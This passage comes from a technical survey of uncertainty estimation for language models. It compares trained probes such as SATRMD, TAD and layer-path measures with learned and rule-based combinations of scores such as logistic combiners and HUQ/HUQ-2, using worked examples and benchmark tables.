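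Two of these choices made a large difference. Earlier attempts averaged the hidden states over the whole answer before computing one distance, and their PRR was usually close to zero or below. Computing a distance for each token first worked better on nearly every dataset. Keeping only the tokens of good answers raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The background correction is less reliable. SATRMD beat SATMD in 20 of 32 comparisons across two models, though for Gemma 2 9B on MedQUAD, graded by ROUGE-L, it raised PRR from −0.36 to 0.61. A trained estimator can therefore do worse than random rejection, as SATMD did here, even on the kind of question it was trained on.

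The next table compares the PRR of SATRMD alone with that of other scores for Llama 3.1 8B on eight of the eleven datasets. The quality measure is accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the rest.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Perplexity | SAPLMA | SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| PubMedQA | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
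| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Both trained estimators do better than sequence probability on long answers and mathematics, but worse on the last three datasets, which have short answers. Gemma shows the same pattern, except that sequence probability also does better on MMLU, by 0.78 to 0.54. Across both models and both grading methods, SATRMD beats sequence probability in 21 of 32 comparisons and SAPLMA in 22.

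Part of this lead comes from the weakness of sequence probability on long answers. For Gemma on MedQUAD, graded by ROUGE-L, sequence probability has a PRR of −0.39, while SATRMD has 0.61 and perplexity has 0.76. If SATRMD is compared each time with the better of sequence probability and perplexity, it wins only 15 of 32 comparisons. This test is harsh because an operator does not know in advance which of the two will do better, but an operator with enough marked answers to train SATRMD also has enough to find out.

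The results for single claims are similar. With Mistral 7B, SATRMD alone had an AUROC of 0.647 for detecting false claims in long texts, just above the 0.620 of a simple claim probability. A more refined score computed from the output probabilities reached 0.716 without training. SAPLMA scored 0.489, which is no better than chance.

### Carrying doubt from token to token

Token probabilities can be misleadingly high after a mistake, because the model computes each one given the text so far, as though that text were correct. If the first word of an answer is a doubtful guess, it gets a low probability, but the words that follow may fit the guess well and get high ones. The average over the whole answer then barely reflects the first word's low probability.

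Vazhentsev and colleagues explain the remedy in *Unconditional Truthfulness* with a simplified model in which each token is either true or false and depends only on the token before it. If $t_i$ is the probability that token $i$ is true,

$$t_i = P(\text{true} \mid \text{previous true})\; t_{i-1} + P(\text{true} \mid \text{previous false})\,(1 - t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95, and a token is true only 5% of the time when the previous one is false. Then $t_2 = 0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.32$, and $t_3 = 0.34$. The model's own probabilities average 0.73, while the corrected ones average 0.32.

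In this simplified setting, the language model supplies the first conditional probability, but nothing supplies the second. An earlier version of *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) trained a regression to estimate the second from the attention weights between neighbouring tokens. These weights determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In Gemma 7B, the immediately preceding token had the largest attention weight in 76% of cases.

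The 2025 version, called TAD, drops the simplified formula and learns the corrected probability directly. For each token, the regression receives:

- the model's probability for that token and for several tokens before it
- the attention weights linking it to those earlier tokens, from every layer and attention head
- the regression's own estimates for the earlier tokens

The target for every token is the grade of the whole answer. When training starts, the estimates for earlier tokens do not exist yet. If their targets were used instead, the regression could fit perfectly by copying the previous token's value, since all tokens in an answer have the same target, and it would learn nothing useful. Training therefore has two stages. The first regression uses only the token probabilities, and the second uses the first one's predictions as the estimates for earlier tokens.

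When the model answers a new question, the first token keeps its ordinary probability. The regression then produces an estimate for each later token in turn, using the previous estimate as an input. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average estimate.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested TAD on summarization, translation and three kinds of question answering, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured PRR over the first half of the rejection curve. Sequence probability had an average PRR of 0.336 across the datasets. They report that TAD did substantially better than such scores and than earlier trained estimators, including SAPLMA and SATRMD. Their tests indicate that TAD needs both the attention weights and the running estimates.

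### The path through the layers

The probes described so far use the hidden state from one layer, or from several layers separately. Eusebi and colleagues look at how the state changes from layer to layer. Each layer $\ell$ contains a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state. The sums of these vectors up to each layer, written $s_\ell$, trace a path, and the method describes the path's shape at every layer with a few simple measurements.

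One of them, called cumulative coherence, divides the distance from the start by the length of the path:

$$\frac{\lVert s_\ell \rVert}{\lVert m_1 \rVert + \cdots + \lVert m_\ell \rVert}.$$

In a two-dimensional example with two layers, if the first layer adds $(3, 0)$ and the second adds $(0, 4)$, the path is 7 units long and ends 5 units from the start, so its coherence is $5/7$, or about 0.71. If the second layer adds $(-2, 0)$ instead, it undoes most of what the first did. The path is then 5 units long but ends only 1 unit from the start, so its coherence is $1/5$, or 0.2. Other measurements capture how large each contribution is relative to the average, whether it points the same way as the previous one, and whether it points towards the end of the path. Eusebi and colleagues list eleven measurements, but two are numerically identical, which leaves ten per layer.

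A logistic regression then predicts errors from these numbers. Its penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero, which makes it easier to see which measurements and layers the prediction depends on. The complete version also uses the maximum softmax probability. The path measurements alone ranked answers better than maximum softmax probability in 35 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. They did worse in the other ten, six of which used CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset on which maximum softmax probability already ranked answers well.

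For comparison, Eusebi and colleagues trained a larger network on the complete hidden states of all layers. The table shows AURC multiplied by 100 for Llama-3.1-8B, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Maximum softmax probability | Path alone | All hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.5 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| CosmosQA | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 30.1 | 30.5 | 25.5 |
| HaluDial | 29.1 | 24.0 | 19.9 |
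| HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.8 | 13.0 |

The larger network beat maximum softmax probability in 44 of the 45 combinations. In principle it should never do worse, because the last hidden state contains everything the model uses to compute the option probabilities. On HaluSum, which turns summarization into multiple-choice questions, the path measurements capture much of the available signal but miss a good deal that the full states contain. The smaller estimator has the advantage that people can inspect what it has learned. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, unusually large contributions in the last quarter of the layers were associated with errors, while on CosmosQA the signal was weaker and spread across all layers. Eusebi and colleagues fit a new estimator for every model and task, and all their tasks are multiple choice.

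### How many marked answers an estimator needs

The published experiments used very different amounts of training data.

| Estimator | Training data for each model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Correctness probe (Phillips and colleagues) | 700 marked answers |
| Entropy probe (Phillips and colleagues) | 700 questions with ten sampled answers each, no marks |
| SATMD and SATRMD | 2,000 graded answers for summaries and most long answers, 5,000 for short answers and multiple choice, 408 for TruthfulQA |
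| Path through the layers | 6,500 marked answers, plus 1,500 to choose the settings |

Marking answers on public datasets takes little effort because a program can compare each answer with a reference. A clinic that wants an estimator for its own patients' questions may have no references, so a clinician may have to mark the answers. If each answer takes three minutes, marking 700 takes 35 hours and marking 6,500 takes 325 hours.

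Researchers used the larger numbers of answers because they were available, and fewer may be enough. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that training on 200 to 500 answers gave a PRR only slightly below that from 2,000 to 5,000 on most datasets, though not on SamSum and MedQUAD. Their conclusions mainly concern versions of the estimator that also use sequence probability, which needs no labels. An estimator that uses only the distances may need more answers, especially when they are short. In Llama 3.1 8B, each state has 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrix can be inverted only if it is computed from more than 4,096 tokens, and a few hundred short answers do not contain that many.

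A long answer supplies only one mark, as a short one does. TAD obtains a training example from nearly every token, so an answer of 100 tokens supplies about 100 examples, but they all share that mark. When most answers have the same mark, an estimator can learn less than the total number of answers suggests. Gemma 3 4B got only 17% of the MedicalQA questions right, so its 700 training answers included about 120 right ones. For a model that is usually right, mistakes are scarce instead. If it were 95% accurate, an operator would have to mark 2,400 answers to find 120 mistakes.

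## Learning a combination from marked answers

A trained estimator can use other uncertainty scores as features, either instead of hidden states or alongside them. A researcher computes two or more scores for each marked answer, then fits a small model to predict from those scores whether the answer is wrong. The model's prediction is the combined score. Fitting the model to the marked answers sets the weight of each score, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how much to trust a probe compared with semantic entropy.

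Xiong, Santilli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, gave an early reason to expect this to work. They tested existing scores on six datasets and six models and found that scores with similar overall performance were only moderately correlated. Equally good scores that often disagree make partly different mistakes, so one can sometimes correct the other. In their tests, a simple combination of features from a single answer matched or beat the best existing methods, some of which need five to ten samples.

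### A logistic combiner for two scores

Let $u_1$ be the semantic entropy for a question and $u_2$ a correctness probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong. The combined score is

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(b + w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2))}.$$

Phillips and colleagues use this form. The fitting works as it does for a logistic probe, but with two inputs instead of thousands. Suppose the fitting gives $b=-3$, $w_1=1.5$ and $w_2=4$, and the system has three answers to rank.

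| Answer | Semantic entropy | Probe's estimate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

For both A and B, all the sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero and cannot rank them, but the probe's estimate can. The combiner also ranks B as riskier than C, whose samples disagreed, and a threshold of 0.4 would withhold only B.

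The order of the answers depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Changing $b$ adds the same amount to every answer's total inside the exponential, and multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes the gaps between answers but not their order. In the example the ratio is 4 to 1.5, so a rise of 0.10 in the probe's estimate counts as much as a rise of 0.27 in semantic entropy. For ranking, fitting this combiner means finding one number, whereas a probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. The combiner can therefore learn from far fewer marked answers, provided its inputs don't need training.

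A fixed exchange rate is also a limitation. Suppose the marked answers fall into four groups with these error rates:

| | Probe's estimate low | Probe's estimate high |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy zero | 5% wrong | 60% wrong |
| Semantic entropy high | 50% wrong | 55% wrong |

No choice of weights puts these groups in the right order. Ranking the 50% group as riskier than the 5% group requires a positive weight on semantic entropy, but that weight also ranks the 55% group as riskier than the 60% group.

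A decision tree can get the order right by first splitting the answers by semantic entropy and then applying a different rule to the probe's estimate in each branch. A new answer's score is the fraction of training answers in its group that were wrong. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees, each built from a random sample of the answers and random subsets of the scores. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each reducing the errors that remain. Both can represent more complicated relationships than logistic regression, but they can also fit chance patterns when there are few marked answers.

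When one of the inputs is a trained estimator, the combiner should learn from answers that the estimator was not trained on. A probe predicts the marks of its own training answers better than those of new answers, so a combiner fitted to those predictions will give the probe too much weight. Vazhentsev and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because SATRMD's training already uses a separate half of the answers for each stage. Phillips and colleagues train the probe and the combiner on the same 700 answers. They acknowledge that the combiner therefore relies somewhat too heavily on the probe, and that a strong penalty on large weights reduces the problem but does not remove it. The usual remedy is to divide the training answers into parts and score each part with a probe trained on the others.

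### Adding sequence probability to SATRMD

SATRMD, the estimator that measures how far an answer's tokens lie from those of good answers, ends in a linear regression on ten principal components $c_1, \ldots, c_{10}$. Vazhentsev and colleagues add the sequence probability $P$ as an eleventh input:

$$\text{uncertainty} = b + w_1c_1 + \cdots + w_{10}c_{10} + w_{11}P.$$

They tested the combination on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using the same eleven datasets as for SATRMD alone. Five of the datasets have two quality measures, which makes 16 comparisons per model. In each comparison, they ranked 14 methods by PRR, with 1 as the best. On Llama, the combination had a mean rank of 2.94, compared with 7.81 for sequence probability and 5.50 for SAPLMA, the small neural network that reads one layer. The best method without training, which samples five extra answers, had a mean rank of 6.50. On Gemma,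 the combination had a mean rank of 3.31 and sequence probability 8.81.

Mean ranks don't show how large the differences are. Averaging the 16 PRRs for each model gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Sequence probability | SATRMD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The most striking result is Llama's on MMLU, where sequence probability alone had a PRR of 0.405, SATRMD alone had 0.504, and the two combined had 0.816. On Gemma, the combination did not beat sequence probability on MMLU, so the size of the gain may be specific to Llama.

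Most of the improvement over SATRMD comes from short answers. On the four datasets with the shortest answers (CoQA, SciQ, TriviaQA and MMLU), adding sequence probability raised PRR by an average of about 0.18 for each model. On the other 12 results per model, the average gain was 0.03 for Llama and 0.04 for Gemma. This is probably partly because the regression's eleventh input is the probability itself, not its logarithm, and for long answers the probability is nearly always close to zero. For example, a 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a sequence probability of about 0.00003. With any moderate weight, such a small input hardly changes the prediction, so on long answers the combination behaves much like SATRMD alone.

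Across both models, the combination had a higher PRR than sequence probability in 23 of 32 results and a higher PRR than SATRMD in 24. It beat both in 17. In the other 15, which a later section examines, it ranked answers worse than at least one of its parts. On average, the combination would still be the best of the three scores for an operator who had to choose one without testing them.

It also adds little overhead. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 7.6% over ordinary generation, and 5.3% for a version that combines the same two scores with a switching rule. Sampling five more answers adds at least 315%.

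A separate experiment applied the idea to single claims in long texts by Mistral 7B. This time SATRMD was combined with CCP, a score computed from output probabilities for each claim. The study reports AUROC and PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that get flagged.

| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC |
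|---|---|---|
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| Both, by regression | 0.739 | 0.414 |

SATRMD is a much weaker score than CCP, but adding it to CCP helped a little. A score too weak to use alone can still improve a combination if it contains information that the better score lacks. The evidence for claims is limited, though, because it comes from one model.

### Adding a correctness probe to entropy scores

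Phillips and colleagues joined their correctness probe to each of three scores: average log-probability per token, semantic entropy, and the entropy probe. Averaging AUROC over the same four models as before gives:

| Score | TriviaQA, alone | TriviaQA, with probe | BioASQ, alone | BioASQ, with probe | MedicalQA, alone | MedicalQA, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.646 | 0.806 | 0.662 | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.662 |
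| Entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.732 | 0.610 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.702 | 0.691 |

The correctness probe improved both of the scores that take little compute on all three datasets. The paper describes the gains in AUROC as consistent for semantic entropy too, but its detailed results show an average gain only on TriviaQA. With about 150 test questions per model and dataset, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in these averages could be due to chance, so the probe seems to have made little difference to semantic entropy's AUROC.

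The other measures show a similar pattern. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the average E-AURC from 0.094 to 0.078 on TriviaQA, left it almost unchanged on BioASQ, and raised it slightly on MedicalQA. Target calibration error is the average gap between the error rate an operator asks for and the actual error rate. It fell from 8.4 to 5.3 percentage points on TriviaQA but rose on the other two datasets.

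In the same results, adding semantic entropy to the correctness probe raised AUROC in all 12 model-dataset pairs, while adding the probe to semantic entropy raised it in only five. An operator who already has a probe therefore has good reason to add semantic entropy, if there is enough compute for the extra samples. The case for training a probe is weaker when the operator already samples ten answers per question.

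The combination of the two probes may be the most useful result for systems where sampling extra answers is impractical. On TriviaQA its average AUROC was 0.824, almost the same as semantic entropy's 0.826, and it needs no sampled answers after training. Both probes read the last token of the prompt, so the system can also withhold an answer before generating it. On the medical datasets, the combination scored lower than semantic entropy, by about 0.03 on BioASQ and 0.04 on MedicalQA.

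The argument for combining scores is that semantic entropy does poorly when a model repeats the same mistake, which Phillips and colleagues call the "confidently wrong" regime. Adding the probe helped most clearly for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, raising AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 and cutting E-AURC from 0.094 to 0.046.

How much this matters depends on the model. For Llama 3.2 3B on the same dataset, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.884, and using it to withhold answers could bring the error rate below 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions. Across the four models on TriviaQA, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe's estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that both scores put the answers in the same order. The scores therefore disagree, but the correlation doesn't show which is right when they do, so an operator still needs marked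 answers to find out whether combining them helps.

The probe can also help when the target error rate is strict. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, adding it to average log-probability cut the target calibration error from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points. Both scores come from a single pass through the model, so combining them adds almost no computation at inference.

Phillips and colleagues tried a small neural network in place of logistic regression. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, the two methods never differed by more than 0.013 in AUROC. On MedicalQA, logistic regression was better in all 12 comparisons, once by 0.09. The language models answered only about a fifth of the MedicalQA questions correctly, so the network had few right answers to learn from and may have fitted chance patterns.

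### Combining many scores

Chauhan and colleagues gave their combiner up to 19 scores for short answers, 15 for code, and eight for claims in long answers. The scores include sequence probability, token entropy, several measures of agreement among ten samples, and the model's assessment of its own answer. For claims, most of the scores measure how widely the sampled answers support the claim. The scores need no training, and they don't use hidden states, because all four models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) are available only as hosted services.

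The study compares four combiners:

- **Weighted average:** the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and a search program picks the set with the highest AUROC on the training answers.
- **Logistic regression:** the weights can be negative, and a penalty keeps them small or sets some of them to zero.
- **Random forest:** 200 or 500 trees, each between four and eight splits deep at most.
- **Gradient boosting:** 50 to 200 trees, each at most three to five splits deep.

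The penalty in logistic regression matters because many of the scores, such as sequence probability and lowest token probability, often rise and fall together. Without the penalty, these scores could get large weights with opposite signs, as the layer distances in SATRMD could.

The nine datasets cover mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code, and facts about rivers and mushrooms. Two sets of programming problems count as one, so there are eight datasets and four models, which give 32 settings. Averaged over the study's 25 random splits, the best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. It also had the highest PRR in 30 settings.

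Chauhan and colleagues point out that they chose the best single score on the test data, so an operator choosing in advance would probably do worse. The best combiner also benefits from hindsight, because it is the best of four on the test data. Comparing each combiner's published AUROC with that of the best single score in every setting shows how the combiner does without that advantage. The published figures have two decimal places, so small differences appear as ties.

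| Combiner | Better than the best single score | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 |

An operator who chose logistic regression in advance would have matched or beaten the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. The gains are small, however, averaging about 0.02 in AUROC across all 32. The largest was 0.07, for Gemini-2.5-Pro on a set of mathematics problems.

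A larger benefit comes from not having to know which single score to use. P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the BigMath problems but 0.68 for GPT-4o on the same problems. Averaging over the 20 settings with short answers shows what this kind of variation costs:

| Choice | Average AUROC |
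|---|---|
| The best score to use everywhere | 0.75 |
| The best single score for each setting | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression in every setting | 0.81 |

The score in the top row is entailment probability, the average probability that the answer and a sampled answer imply each other. An operator who used it in every setting would lose 0.06 compared with logistic regression. An operator with enough marked answers to pick a good score for each setting would lose only about 0.02.

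Chauhan and colleagues also tested combiners that use only the scores that need no token probabilities, which is useful for hosted models that don't provide them. The best combiner beat the best of those scores alone in 19 of 20 short-answer settings. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the full set of scores, so the paper is a little generous in describing the text-only version as nearly as effective.

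Combining six scores computed from a single answer's token probabilities alone helped in just 11 of 20 settings, and the average AUROC was 0.73. All six scores summarize the same list of probabilities, so each adds little to the others. This result seems at odds with Xiong and colleagues' success in combining single-sample features, although they tested older models and may have had more varied features.

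Combining scores also improved calibration. In 29 of 32 settings, a combiner had the lowest expected calibration error of any score tested. On SimpleQA, where Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 31% of questions correctly, its sequence probability had a calibration error of 0.55, which logistic regression reduced to 0.08. The weighted average still had an error of 0.42 because its weights are chosen only for ranking, so its scores need not match the actual error rate. For an operator applying Chow's rule with a stated penalty, logistic regression, a random forest, or a recalibrated weighted average is therefore more suitable than the raw weighted average.

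### Other learned combinations

According to Chauhan and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, also found that linear combinations beat the best individual score with as few as 100 marked answers. A single decision tree generally did poorly in that study, but Chauhan and colleagues' forests did much better, probably because averaging many trees cancels out some of the noise in each one.

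Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a combiner for content moderation. A model decides whether a post breaks a rule, and the system either accepts the decision or sends it to a human reviewer. The inputs are the maximum softmax probability, the entropy over the five most likely tokens, the gap between the top two, the model's stated confidence, and two flags. The flags mark posts that contain too little evidence to decide and cases that the written policy doesn't cover. A ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights, predicts whether the model's decision is right.

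The flags give the reviewer a reason as well as a score. A post with too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy can lead to a change in the guidelines. Bachar and colleagues left out features based on the model's written reasoning because asking for reasoning inflated the model's confidence and worsened its calibration. They report better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than with existing scores.

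*HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) combines the signals at an earlier stage, for models that answer questions about images. It trains one network on the question, the answer's tokens, the probability of each token, and the hidden states, rather than computing two scores and then joining them. The network can learn, for instance, that a low probability matters more on one word than on another. Across four models, the method matched or beat existing ones, with gains of up to 5% in AUROC and 9% in PRR. It has many more weights to fit than a logistic combiner, and the trained network is harder to inspect. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses measurements of hidden states to adjust the confidence that a model's output probabilities suggest.

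### How many marked answers a combiner needs

Chauhan and colleagues varied the number of marked answers used for training. For short answers, AUROC levelled off at different points:

| Combiner | Marked answers |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 100 to 200 |
| Logistic regression | 200 to 300 in most settings, 400 to 500 on some datasets |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 300 to 500 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 100 to 200 marked answers for logistic regression as well, so the number probably depends on the dataset. Combinations often beat the best single score with 100 to 200 marked answers, but the figure of 30 in 32 comes from the full training sets, which contain 700 answers for most of the short-answer tasks. For long answers, the simpler combiners levelled off after a tenth to a fifth of the data. On the mushroom questions, that is only about 8 to 17 answers, although each contains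 around 32 marked claims.

Like other trained estimators, a learned combination has few mistakes to train on when the model is accurate. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 94% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 marked answers would contain only about six mistakes to use in learning the weights of 19 scores.

When a combiner includes a trained estimator, marked answers are needed to train both the estimator and the combiner. Even so, Vazhentsev and colleagues' combination clearly beat sequence probability on MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU with fewer than 200 marked answers.

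Combining scores adds negligible marking, but it adds computation for every new question. Chauhan and colleagues argue that the extra work is negligible because anyone who wants to pick the best single score also needs marked answers, but this argument covers only the marking. An operator who picks one score computes only that score for each new question, while a combiner needs all its inputs. For a short answer, that means ten extra samples, at least one self-assessment, and between 10 and 55 comparisons of meaning for each score that compares samples. For a long answer, it means ten more long answers and 21 calls to a second model to split the answers into claims and merge the duplicates, followed by a check of every claim against every sample. Logistic regression can reduce this computation if its penalty sets some weights to zero, since the operator can stop computing those scores.

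Marking 200 answers takes ten hours at three minutes each. All the results above come from test questions of the same kind as the training questions, so a clinic would need to mark answers to its own patients' questions to expect similar gains.

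## Combining scores by formulas and switching rules

An operator with few marked answers can choose the combining formula in advance instead of fitting a weight for every score. Such formulas have either no settings to tune or only two or three. A regression's weights correct for differences in units between scores, but a fixed formula needs an explicit step to do this.

### Putting scores on a common scale

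Suppose a system has answered five questions, and each answer has two uncertainty scores. The first is 1 minus the sequence probability $P$, and lies between 0 and 1. The second is the Mahalanobis distance from good answers, which has no upper limit.

| Answer | $1-P$ | Distance | Raw sum | Standardised sum | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 100 | 100.1 | 0.58 | 4 |
| B | 0.30 | 22 | 22.3 | −1.36 | 1 |
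| C | 0.50 | 25 | 25.5 | −0.55 | 3 |
| D | 0.70 | 28 | 28.7 | 0.26 | 5 |
| E | 0.90 | 31 | 31.9 | 1.07 | 7 |

The raw sum orders the answers B, C, D, E, A, as distance alone does, because the probabilities differ by less than 1, which is too little to change the order.

Standardising a score means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that both scores vary by about the same amount. After standardising, A moves ahead of E. Ranking replaces each score with the number of answers that have a lower score, so A gets 0 for its probability and 4 for its distance. With ranks, A moves ahead of D as well.

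The two methods disagree about A because its distance is so extreme. Ranks ignore how extreme it is, so A would get the same total if its distance were 32. This loses useful information if a distance of 100 is a real warning. Standardising keeps that information, but one extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. The other four distances end up between −0.65 and −0.35, so they hardly affect how those answers rank against each other.

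A deployed system usually receives one question at a time, so it has no batch to rank. Instead, it can compare each new answer with a stored set of reference answers. For each type of score, $R(u)$ is the number of reference answers that score below $u$. With 1,000 reference answers, $R$ runs from 0 to 1,000 for both scores, and the system can add or average the results.

### Switching between scores with HUQ

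A weighted sum of ranks can hide high uncertainty on one score when the other score indicates low uncertainty. For example, a doctor's note may be written in the usual style but fit two diagnoses equally well. Its hidden state lies close to those of familiar notes, so its distance is small, but the classifier splits its probability between the two diagnoses. Averaging in the small distance makes the case look safer than it is.

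*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called HUQ, which switches between formulas. HUQ distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a note fits two diagnoses, and HUQ measures it by low softmax confidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a note resembles nothing in the training data, and HUQ measures it by distance.

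Let $u_P$ be the uncertainty from the probabilities and $u_D$ the uncertainty from the distance. HUQ has two thresholds, $\delta_D$ and $\delta_P$, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{HUQ} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fam}}(u_P) & \text{if } u_D \le \delta_D \text{ and } u_P \le \delta_P \\ R(u_P) & \text{if } u_D \le \delta_D \text{ and } u_P > \delta_P \\ (1-\alpha)R(u_D) + \alpha R(u_P) & \text{if } u_D > \delta_D \end{cases}$$

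The top line covers familiar, clear cases, and $R_{\text{fam}}$ counts only the familiar reference answers, those with a distance of at most $\delta_D$. The middle line covers familiar but ambiguous cases. Both lines use distance only to determine what is familiar. Only unfamiliar cases get the weighted sum.

For example, take 1,000 reference answers, 600 of them familiar, and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| New answer | $R(u_D)$ | $R(u_P)$ | $R_{\text{fam}}(u_P)$ | Weighted sum | HUQ |
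|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 200 | 380 | 240 | 290 | 240 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 300 | 850 | not used | 575 | 850 |
| Unfamiliar, confident | 900 | 300 | not used | 600 | 600 |
| Unfamiliar, doubtful | 700 | 900 | not used | 800 | 800 |

The weighted sum ranks the ambiguous answer as slightly safer than the unfamiliar, confident one. HUQ ranks it as much riskier.

The operator picks $\delta_D$, $\delta_P$ and $\alpha$ by trying different values and keeping those that rank a set of marked answers best. Some settings make HUQ rank answers by one score alone. If $\delta_D$ is above every distance and $\delta_P$ is below every value of $u_P$, HUQ ranks them by probability. If $\delta_D$ is below every distance and $\alpha$ is 0, it ranks them by distance. Tuning can therefore switch off a score that doesn't help, provided there are enough marked answers to show that it doesn't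 help.

### HUQ for generated answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted the rule to generated text by using 1 minus the sequence probability as $u_P$ and SATRMD, their trained distance-based estimator, as $u_D$. They tuned the settings on the same half of the training answers they used to fit SATRMD's regression. SATRMD may therefore look slightly too reliable during tuning, though the effect should be small because the regression has only ten weights plus a constant.

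On SciQ, a set of science questions, the switching rule HUQ had a PRR of 0.653 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sequence probability alone had 0.582, and SATRMD alone had 0.542. The regression that combines these two scores also had 0.542, so it gained nothing from the probability, while HUQ used it well. On MMLU, the regression did better than HUQ, with 0.816 compared with 0.609.

Averaging the 16 results for each model puts HUQ just behind the regression.

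| Model | Sequence probability | SATRMD | HUQ | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The regression had a higher PRR than HUQ in 19 of the 32 comparisons, and HUQ had the higher PRR in the other 13. But HUQ beat sequence probability in 26 comparisons, while the regression beat it in 23. HUQ trailed sequence probability in five comparisons, by at most 0.05, while the regression's largest deficit was 0.08. HUQ and sequence probability tied on CoQA with Llama, where both had a PRR of 0.450, which suggests that tuning had left SATRMD with little effect on HUQ's ranking.

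HUQ and the regression also scored similarly on single claims in long texts by Mistral 7B, where CCP, a claim-level score computed from the output probabilities, replaced sequence probability. HUQ had a slightly higher AUROC (0.750 vs. 0.739) but a slightly lower PR-AUC (0.410 vs. 0.414).

### HUQ-2 and medical texts

HUQ's switching creates a problem of its own, which the last row of the example shows. The unfamiliar, doubtful answer has higher ranks than the familiar, ambiguous one on both scores, yet its total is lower, 800 against 850. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, describe this fault and a related one, that HUQ compares ranks taken from reference sets of different sizes. Their replacement, HUQ-2, uses one formula for every case. Let $a$ and $d$ be $R(u_P)$ and $R(u_D)$ divided by the number of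 reference answers, so that both lie between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking,

$$\text{HUQ-2} = (1-\alpha)\,d^2\left(1-\frac{a}{c}\right) + \alpha\,a^2\left(1-\frac{d}{c}\right),$$

where $c$ is 1, 2 or 3. Squaring makes a high rank count for much more than a middling one, so one strong warning can dominate. The factors in brackets reduce the weight of each score as the other rises. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, the familiar, ambiguous answer gets 0.33 and the unfamiliar, doubtful one 0.40, which is the order one would expect.

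The formula still has a flaw at $c = 1$. An answer that is more uncertain than every reference answer on both scores has $a = d = 1$, which makes both brackets and the total zero. When the two ranks are equal, the total rises until they reach two-thirds and then falls, so the most uncertain answers would rank among the safest. This does not happen with $c = 2$ or $c = 3$. An operator who tunes HUQ-2 on a small set with few such answers should leave out $c = 1$.

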